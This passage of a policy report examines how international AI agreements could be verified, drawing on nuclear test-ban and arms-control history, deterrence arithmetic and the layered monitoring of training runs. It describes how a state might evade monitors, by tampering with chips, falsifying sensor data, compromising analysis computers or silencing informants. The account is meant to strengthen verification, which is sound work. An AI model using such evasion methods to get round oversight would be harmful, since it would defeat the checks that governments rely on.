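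Automatic triggers would avoid some diplomatic trouble, but they would produce false alarms. One false alarm a day, as in the earlier example of power monitoring, could mean 365 unnecessary visits a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so a large organisation could make that many visits, but they would be expensive. The monitor would probably ask the operator for an explanation before sending anyone. States would also argue over where to set the threshold, and a government that knew the threshold could try to stay just below it.

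Some supporters of an AI slowdown want to place American and Chinese inspectors permanently inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could talk to staff, visit data centres, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. Supporters say this could start soon because companies already keep most of these records, and that the loss of secrecy would be limited because rivals can already steal much of the information.

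For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check that no banned missiles came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is only a partial precedent for inspecting AI companies, because the inspectors monitored what left the factories, a much narrower task than reading a company's messages. A closer AI equivalent would be to station inspectors at a data centre's gates to count chips, perhaps with network taps on the cables.

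| Proposal | Access | Trigger | Cost in secrecy | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspections | A suspected site, at short notice | A request from another state | Moderate, and only during a visit | States may be unwilling to accuse a powerful country or its ally |
| Anomaly-triggered inspections | Continuous outside data, then a visit | Data that cross an agreed line | Moderate, but continuous | False alarms, and disputes over the line |
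| Inspectors inside laboratories | Staff, records, code and data centres | None, because they are always there | Very high | They can't see a laboratory that the state has kept secret |

Concerns about secrecy have blocked inspections before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It recommends inspecting only the largest computing clusters. This would spare most companies from inspection, but inspectors would be less likely to catch an evader using smaller sites.

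Finding qualified inspectors could be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep learning, because AI methods change much faster than chemical weapons do.

### How New START inspections stopped

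Even a successful inspection system can stop working. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. This was a notable achievement, since the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on a yearly quota for test-ban inspections in 1962–63. According to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), the 18 consisted of ten visits to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones.

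The United States and Russia each carried out only two New START inspections in 2020, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, so the rate of 18 a year each did not last until 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) counts 328 inspections by the two sides together from February 2011 to early 2020, including four in 2020. The other 324 match nine years of 18 inspections by each side.

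The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, from mid-2021 the two governments discussed restarting them but could not agree, and in August 2022 Russia barred inspections of its sites. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and inspections had not resumed when it expired in February 2026.

A similar interruption in inspections could do more damage to an AI agreement. Long-range missiles and submarines take years to build, but a developer could complete a large training run during a pause of a few months. An agreement would therefore need cameras, sealed meters or other equipment that keeps recording when inspectors can't travel.

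### Informants and interviews

Inspectors often need someone to tell them where to look. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering its secret weapons programme. After the war, an Iraqi defector told American officials that Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnetic machines called calutrons. In June 1991, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks removing the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the next month.

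The defector described the programme, the inspectors obtained photographs that other governments could see, and neither could have provided the other's evidence. But the inspectors had exceptional rights, which the UN Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat. A state that joined an AI agreement voluntarily would be unlikely to accept them.

AI projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as data-centre workers and suppliers' staff.

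The rule used earlier for random checks also applies to leaks. If each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of informing the monitor, the chance that at least one will is about 3% with 30 people, 25% with 287 and 71% with 1,254. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true probability, but they show why a larger workforce makes a secret harder to keep. A developer that wants to defeat the technical checks, for example by tampering with chips or falsifying sensor readings, also has to tell more people about the secret.

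A state's security service can make leaks less likely by choosing loyal staff, monitoring their communications, stopping them from leaving the country and threatening them with prison. If this reduced each person's probability of informing to one in ten thousand, the chance of a leak from 1,254 people would fall to about 12%. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state might use only a small, vetted team, and that AI systems that can do more of the engineering would make small teams more practical. They suggest that developers could be required to train such systems to report violations, though the people in charge might remove that behaviour.

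A company's employees are easier to reach because their own government may want to know about the violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends legal protection, anonymous reporting channels and rewards. It cites an American programme that pays 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties to people who report financial violations. In 2016, Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million after three whistleblowers exposed its misuse of customers' money. The whistleblowers shared $83 million. Such a reward is less useful to someone who can't safely leave the country to spend it.

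Regular interviews could help when employees are afraid to contact a monitor. If inspectors interview everyone, attending an interview doesn't mark anyone as an informant. Interviewers can also compare accounts and look for contradictions. But a government could coach its staff or punish them afterwards. Baker and colleagues say the method depends on whether people involved in the violation can lie without being caught. They mention better lie-detection technology as a possible aid, but warn that governments could abuse it.

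An agreement would also need rules for how a monitor can use an informant's report. The test-ban treaty appears to rule out an inspection request based only on such a report, because its wording refers to seismic and other technical information. Copying that wording could be a serious mistake for AI, where informants may provide the best evidence of a hidden training run. But a state could invent an informant to gain access to a rival's laboratory. One compromise would be to let a small international team question the informant in private and look for supporting evidence before the vote.

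### Payments and purchases

Financial records can sometimes provide supporting evidence. At about $40,000 each, 5,000 H100s would cost $200 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests comparing large payments for AI hardware with customs records, and looking for places that import many more chips than their declared data centres need. The paper also describes a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds.

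Monitors could also follow individual purchases. Under an American programme called Blue Lantern, officials check some foreign buyers of military equipment before approving a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Similar checks on AI chip sales could reveal that a buyer doesn't exist or has no data centre for the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose auditing AI companies' accounts and checking whether their spending makes sense. If a major AI company claimed to have used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, for example, a monitor should ask why. An evader could forge the documents, but it would also need accountants and managers to keep quiet.

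These methods are less useful against a government. It can hide $200 million in a secret budget, buy chips from a domestic manufacturer and order its banks not to report a payment. Foreign suppliers may still have records of the specialised equipment it had to import, and intelligence agencies may intercept messages about the purchases. But Baker and colleagues note that other countries find it hard to verify national intelligence findings, and an agency that shared its evidence might expose the source.

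## What size of hidden run matters and how much certainty is enough

No monitoring system is certain to catch every violation, so governments have to decide which ones they can tolerate missing. For nuclear tests, American reviewers compared the yield that a state could hide with what it could learn from a test of that yield. An AI agreement needs a similar comparison for training runs, and a standard of proof for the violations that matter.

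### What a small nuclear test is worth

The National Research Council listed what a state might achieve by testing underground at different yields. The table shortens its list.

| Yield | Chance of escaping notice | Possible gain for a less experienced state | Further gain for an experienced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Good | Practice with weapons physics | Safety tests, checks of some simple designs |
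| 1 to 100 tons | Depends heavily on location | Safety tests, work on simple designs | Low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Poor, but better with evasion | Better implosion designs | Proof tests of compact weapons |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Very poor | First work on boosted weapons | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kilotons | None | Eventually, full tests of thermonuclear weapons | New strategic weapons |

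Boosted weapons use a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more powerful, and thermonuclear weapons add a separate fusion stage. The most valuable tests are the hardest to hide. Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests before they could trust a strategic weapon unlike those they have already tested, and monitors would probably detect such tests even if either country tried to hide them.

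A less experienced country might use small tests to develop a crude fission weapon that could threaten its region. But a country with enough fissile material could build a simple weapon without testing, so even a perfectly enforced test ban wouldn't stop it. The Council also thought the United States could very probably respond to such threats without testing again. The Council could therefore accept that some small tests would go unnoticed.

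### Why the dangerous size of a training run keeps falling

This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

where C₀ is the requirement today. With r = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

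The true rate is very uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how much the rate matters for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, again assuming H100s run at 40% of peak speed. The tenfold row is an intermediate case.

| Yearly reduction | Needed after two years (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
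|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 3,600 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | about 320 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 9 | 1.1 years |

Governments would have several years to adjust a threshold at the slow end, but at the fast end it could be out of date before they finished negotiating it.

Barnett describes two ways this progress weakens an agreement. Developers in monitored data centres could train dangerous models without exceeding the legal limit, so governments would have to lower it. Later, clusters too small to monitor would be enough to train them. Sixteen H100s, the registration limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to that level in less than six years at the slowest of these rates, and in about a year and a half at the fastest.

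Barnett therefore supports restricting research that makes training more efficient. He rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. But checking compliance would be hard, since a state might refuse to let inspectors into its military research programmes even if it had nothing to hide.

A hidden developer may also not need to train a model from scratch. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, and further training on an existing model can take far less computing than the original run. Similarly, the National Research Council says a country could develop a more advanced nuclear weapon without testing if another state gave it a proven design.

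Missing a training run may also be harder to put right than missing a nuclear test. After a successful test, a state still has to build its weapons. A leading AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett thinks a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

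### How far behind a hidden project would be

These figures apply only if the hidden developer knows the best methods. It may not, particularly if the leading companies keep theirs secret. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. He also warns that recruitment would be less of an obstacle if AI systems could do the research themselves.

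A hidden project would probably also have far fewer chips than the leading open ones. Suppose it uses the same methods but has only a hundredth of the computing. Its delay in reaching the leader's current level is roughly

delay in years = log(100) / log(g)

where g is the yearly growth in effective computing, which counts both extra chips and better methods. If effective computing grows threefold a year, the hidden project is about four years behind. If it grows tenfold, the delay is only two years, though the gap in computing is the same.

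How reassuring this is depends on the agreement. If developers only have to declare their runs, lawful projects keep growing and a small hidden one stays behind, which is partly why the Plan A forecasters could tolerate some missing chips. Under a fixed ceiling, lawful projects stop growing, and a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be ten times larger than any the draft treaty allows.

The answer also depends on what governments fear. If they worry about a rival gaining the lead, a hidden project four years behind is not much of a threat. If they worry about a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the delay gives them time to prepare, but the project could still reach that capability.

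### Three inspections or seven

Even if governments agree on which runs matter, they still have to decide how sure they want to be of catching them. Test-ban negotiators faced this decision in early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide evidence, but they would also create opportunities for spying. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

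Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Better seismology could raise the chance of catching a secret test, but it couldn't settle how high that chance needed to be. Suppose, as a made-up example, that instruments leave 70 events a year unexplained and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors pick events at random, three inspections have a 4% chance of including the test, and seven have a 10% chance. If better instruments reduce the list to ten events, three inspections have a 30% chance.

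Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Governments will have to agree on how large a hidden run the monitor must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. In the test-ban debate, opponents assumed that an evader would succeed at decoupling, while supporters emphasised how difficult it was. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science. Daley warns that some objections to an AI agreement will identify real defects, while others will be attempts to block it.

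He also describes a vicious circle. A state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves other states less certain that it is complying. Critics within those states then demand stricter monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools don't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden run might also reveal a laboratory's research schedule or a country's capacity to expand its computing.

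The history only partly supports Daley. The number of inspections was one of several disagreements in 1963, so a compromise on five might not have produced a treaty. Daley also doesn't claim that all standards are equally good. Instruments have measurable limits and false-alarm rates that restrict what politicians can reasonably demand.

### When the risk of being caught deters cheating

One way to choose a standard is to ask what chance of detection would persuade a state not to cheat. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for an opponent that cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. Such a state stays honest if

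p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is what the state would lose if caught, and G is what it would gain by cheating. If the gain is worth 100 units and getting caught costs 500, any chance of detection above 20% is enough. A monitor could miss most violations and still prevent them.

The National Research Council assumed a much more cautious evader, judging that a state planning a secret test would accept at most a 10% chance of detection. By this formula, such a state thinks it would lose about ten times as much from getting caught as it could gain from the test.

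The calculation changes if the gain is enormous. Suppose a hidden model would give a state a lasting lead worth 2,000 units. Losing 500 wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, as long as it could keep the model. But if the monitor always detected violations early enough to stop the run, the state would gain only when it escaped detection. The condition would then be

p × L > (1 − p) × G

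and a chance of detection above 80% would deter it. Daley makes a similar point about timing when he writes that a system that discovers a run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

The size of L depends on other governments. In 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that what matters after detection is the political and military response, because this determines whether the cheater gains in the end. *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (DiNanno, 2026) quotes Iklé and accuses China of a secret test. A state might also expect other governments to do nothing. If the monitor has a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and other governments then have only a 30% chance of believing the evidence and acting, the chance of punishment is 18%, which would be just too low to deter cheating in the first example.

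The model also assumes that leaders calculate carefully and have good information, but a security service might tell its leaders that a project is safer than it is. Leaders who think a rival is already cheating may see much more to gain from cheating themselves.

### How false alarms weaken deterrence

Governments may hesitate to act because most alarms can be false even when the monitoring is fairly accurate. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

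P(violation given alarm) = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of cases that involve cheating, p is the chance of an alarm when a state cheats, and f is the chance of an alarm when it doesn't.

Suppose a monitor carries out 1,000 reviews, 20 of which involve a hidden run. It raises an alarm in half of those 20 and in 5% of the other 980. That makes 10 genuine alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 17% of the alarms are genuine. If violations were a tenth as common, about 2% would be.

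A government that knows this will want more evidence before it imposes sanctions. If governments punished every alarm, honest states would sometimes suffer too, which would reduce their reason to stay honest. Cheating would then add only (p − f) × L to a state's expected loss. With the figures above and a loss of 500 units, this is 225, still more than the gain of 100. But if a more sensitive monitor raised an alarm in 70% of the dishonest cases and 55% of the honest ones, the added loss would fall to 75. A state would then gain by cheating, even though the monitor would catch more cheaters than before.

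A second check works much better. Suppose inspectors visit after every alarm, find evidence in 80% of the genuine cases, and wrongly report a violation in 1% of the others. On average, they would confirm eight of the ten genuine alarms and about 0.5 false alarms, so a confirmed alarm would be about 94% likely to be genuine. The overall chance of catching a cheater falls from 50% to 40%, which is still twice what deterrence requires in the first example.

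### The disputed signal of June 2020

The American accusation against China shows what happens when states can't arrange a second check. DiNanno said China had hidden a nuclear test in June 2020, but he gave no yield for it. He mentioned yields in the hundreds of tons only for tests he said China was preparing to conduct. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) makes the same distinction.

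Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, reported nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) disclosed the two very small seismic events in a second statement. The statements don't contradict each other, because nobody could identify the events from those data.

Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nor test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports that he said the signal fitted neither mining nor an earthquake and that he had also relied on additional data.

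The formula used earlier for stable regions gives a rough yield for an ordinary explosion of that magnitude:

Y = 10^(2.75 − 4.45) ≈ 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons

The National Research Council considers it plausible that a cavity in hard rock would weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so the same signal could come from a decoupled test of 400 to 800 tons. In a geologically active region, the yields could be about four times higher. Magnitude alone can't rule out a chemical explosion or a small earthquake, so analysts would also have to examine the shape of the waves or use other intelligence.

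*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) considers three explanations for the network's failure to report a test: the event was too small for the network, the data centre missed it, or there was no event. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, says that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American claim by 17 February. The defence news site TWZ noted that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such a Chinese test. This doesn't disprove the claim; a former senior American official told Hansler and Atwood that the government had since declassified information about it.

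Both governments also have a stake in the dispute. The previous autumn, Trump had called for American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China says the United States invented the accusation as an excuse to resume testing.

In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the American and Chinese governments had been quietly discussing China's nuclear arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* reports that the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. The data may help analysts interpret similar signals, but can't replace an inspection at Lop Nor.

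If the accusation is true, China avoided a public charge for more than five years, and most governments couldn't check the charge when it came. If it is false, China has no accepted way to clear its name. Both possibilities weaken deterrence, because states may go unpunished when they cheat and remain under suspicion even when they comply. Daley recommends that the parties to an AI agreement decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. For disputed evidence, he suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would protect secret methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

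### The record of nuclear verification

Past agreements offer some evidence about how often monitoring fails. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker reviewed test bans, American-Russian arms limits and agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. In each group, the strongest widely adopted monitoring system had no known major failure. Baker found only a few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems, and the monitors detected all of them.

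Earlier, weaker systems did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under basic IAEA safeguards, which focused on declared sites. The agency didn't discover the facilities through those safeguards, although all four weapons programmes ended or came to light before producing a bomb. Iraq's near-success persuaded governments to give inspectors more powers.

The good record is limited evidence because few states have challenged the strongest verification systems. Under the expanded IAEA safeguards, Iran is the only known case of a state that seemed to be pursuing nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia is widely believed to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than a treaty allowed. The test-ban network detected all six North Korean tests, but North Korea announced them. Even if a system detects six violations out of six, its failure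 rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that the known cases are typical, but a well-hidden violation would be missing from the record.

Baker acknowledges this problem but gives reasons to think that few such secrets remain. States often want others to know about their nuclear weapons, to deter enemies or gain prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons seem weaker for AI, since a state could use a hidden model for research or espionage without telling anyone. His review also came out in 2023, three years before the accusation against China. If that accusation is correct, the strongest test-ban system failed to identify a state's test, although the test was too small for the system to identify reliably.

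Governments have also accepted less certainty than one might expect from their speeches. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states under its expanded safeguards agreements. The agreements stayed in force during these evaluations. Nuclear monitoring could improve after its early failures, but an AI monitor might have no chance to improve if the first run it missed produced a catastrophic model.

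### Do six layers give six independent checks?

Baker and colleagues hope to make such a failure unlikely by combining the six approaches described at the start, which they call "largely independent" layers. Each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness | What it shares with other layers |
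|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip did | Flawed designs, untrustworthy suppliers | Needs access to the chips |
| Network taps | Data that passed between chips | Unproven analysis, difficult installation | Needs access and secured computers |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Evidence that declared work explains all chip use | Measurement errors, tampering | Needs access and secured computers |
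| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few or loyal accomplices | Depends on people the state may control |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | People who lie well | Depends on people the state may control |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking, intercepted messages | Findings that others can't check | Partly depends on the same people |

The layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both need secured computers to analyse their data, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. Equipment can monitor only the chips it is attached to, so all three technical layers also need chip records to deal with hidden sites. The other three layers all face the same opponent, the state's security service.

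Suppose that each layer has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If all six were independent, the product rule gives a 1.6% chance that every one of them would miss it. Now add a 20% chance that a shared flaw defeats all the equipment, and a 30% chance that the security service silences every human source. If neither happens, each layer still has a 50% chance of missing the violation. The chance that all the equipment misses it is

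0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.30

and the same calculation gives about 0.39 for the human sources. Even if the two groups are independent of each other, the chance that both miss the violation is now about 12%, more than seven times the first estimate.

A system with a 12% failure rate would catch 88% of violations, far more than the 20% needed for deterrence in the first example. It would also meet the 80% standard in the example with the enormous gain, but only if every detection came before the run finished. A government that believes one hidden run could be catastrophic may find 12% too high, however well the system deters violations.

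Until the technical layers are ready, a monitor would have only human sources. Under the same invented figures, those sources would have a 61% chance of detecting a hidden run. Estimating the real figures will take experiments. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teams, which try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Daley proposes that both sides agree on the assumptions of such tests beforehand and that independent teams repeat the tests. At least some red teams should attack several layers at once, because testing each layer separately could miss weaknesses that the layers share.
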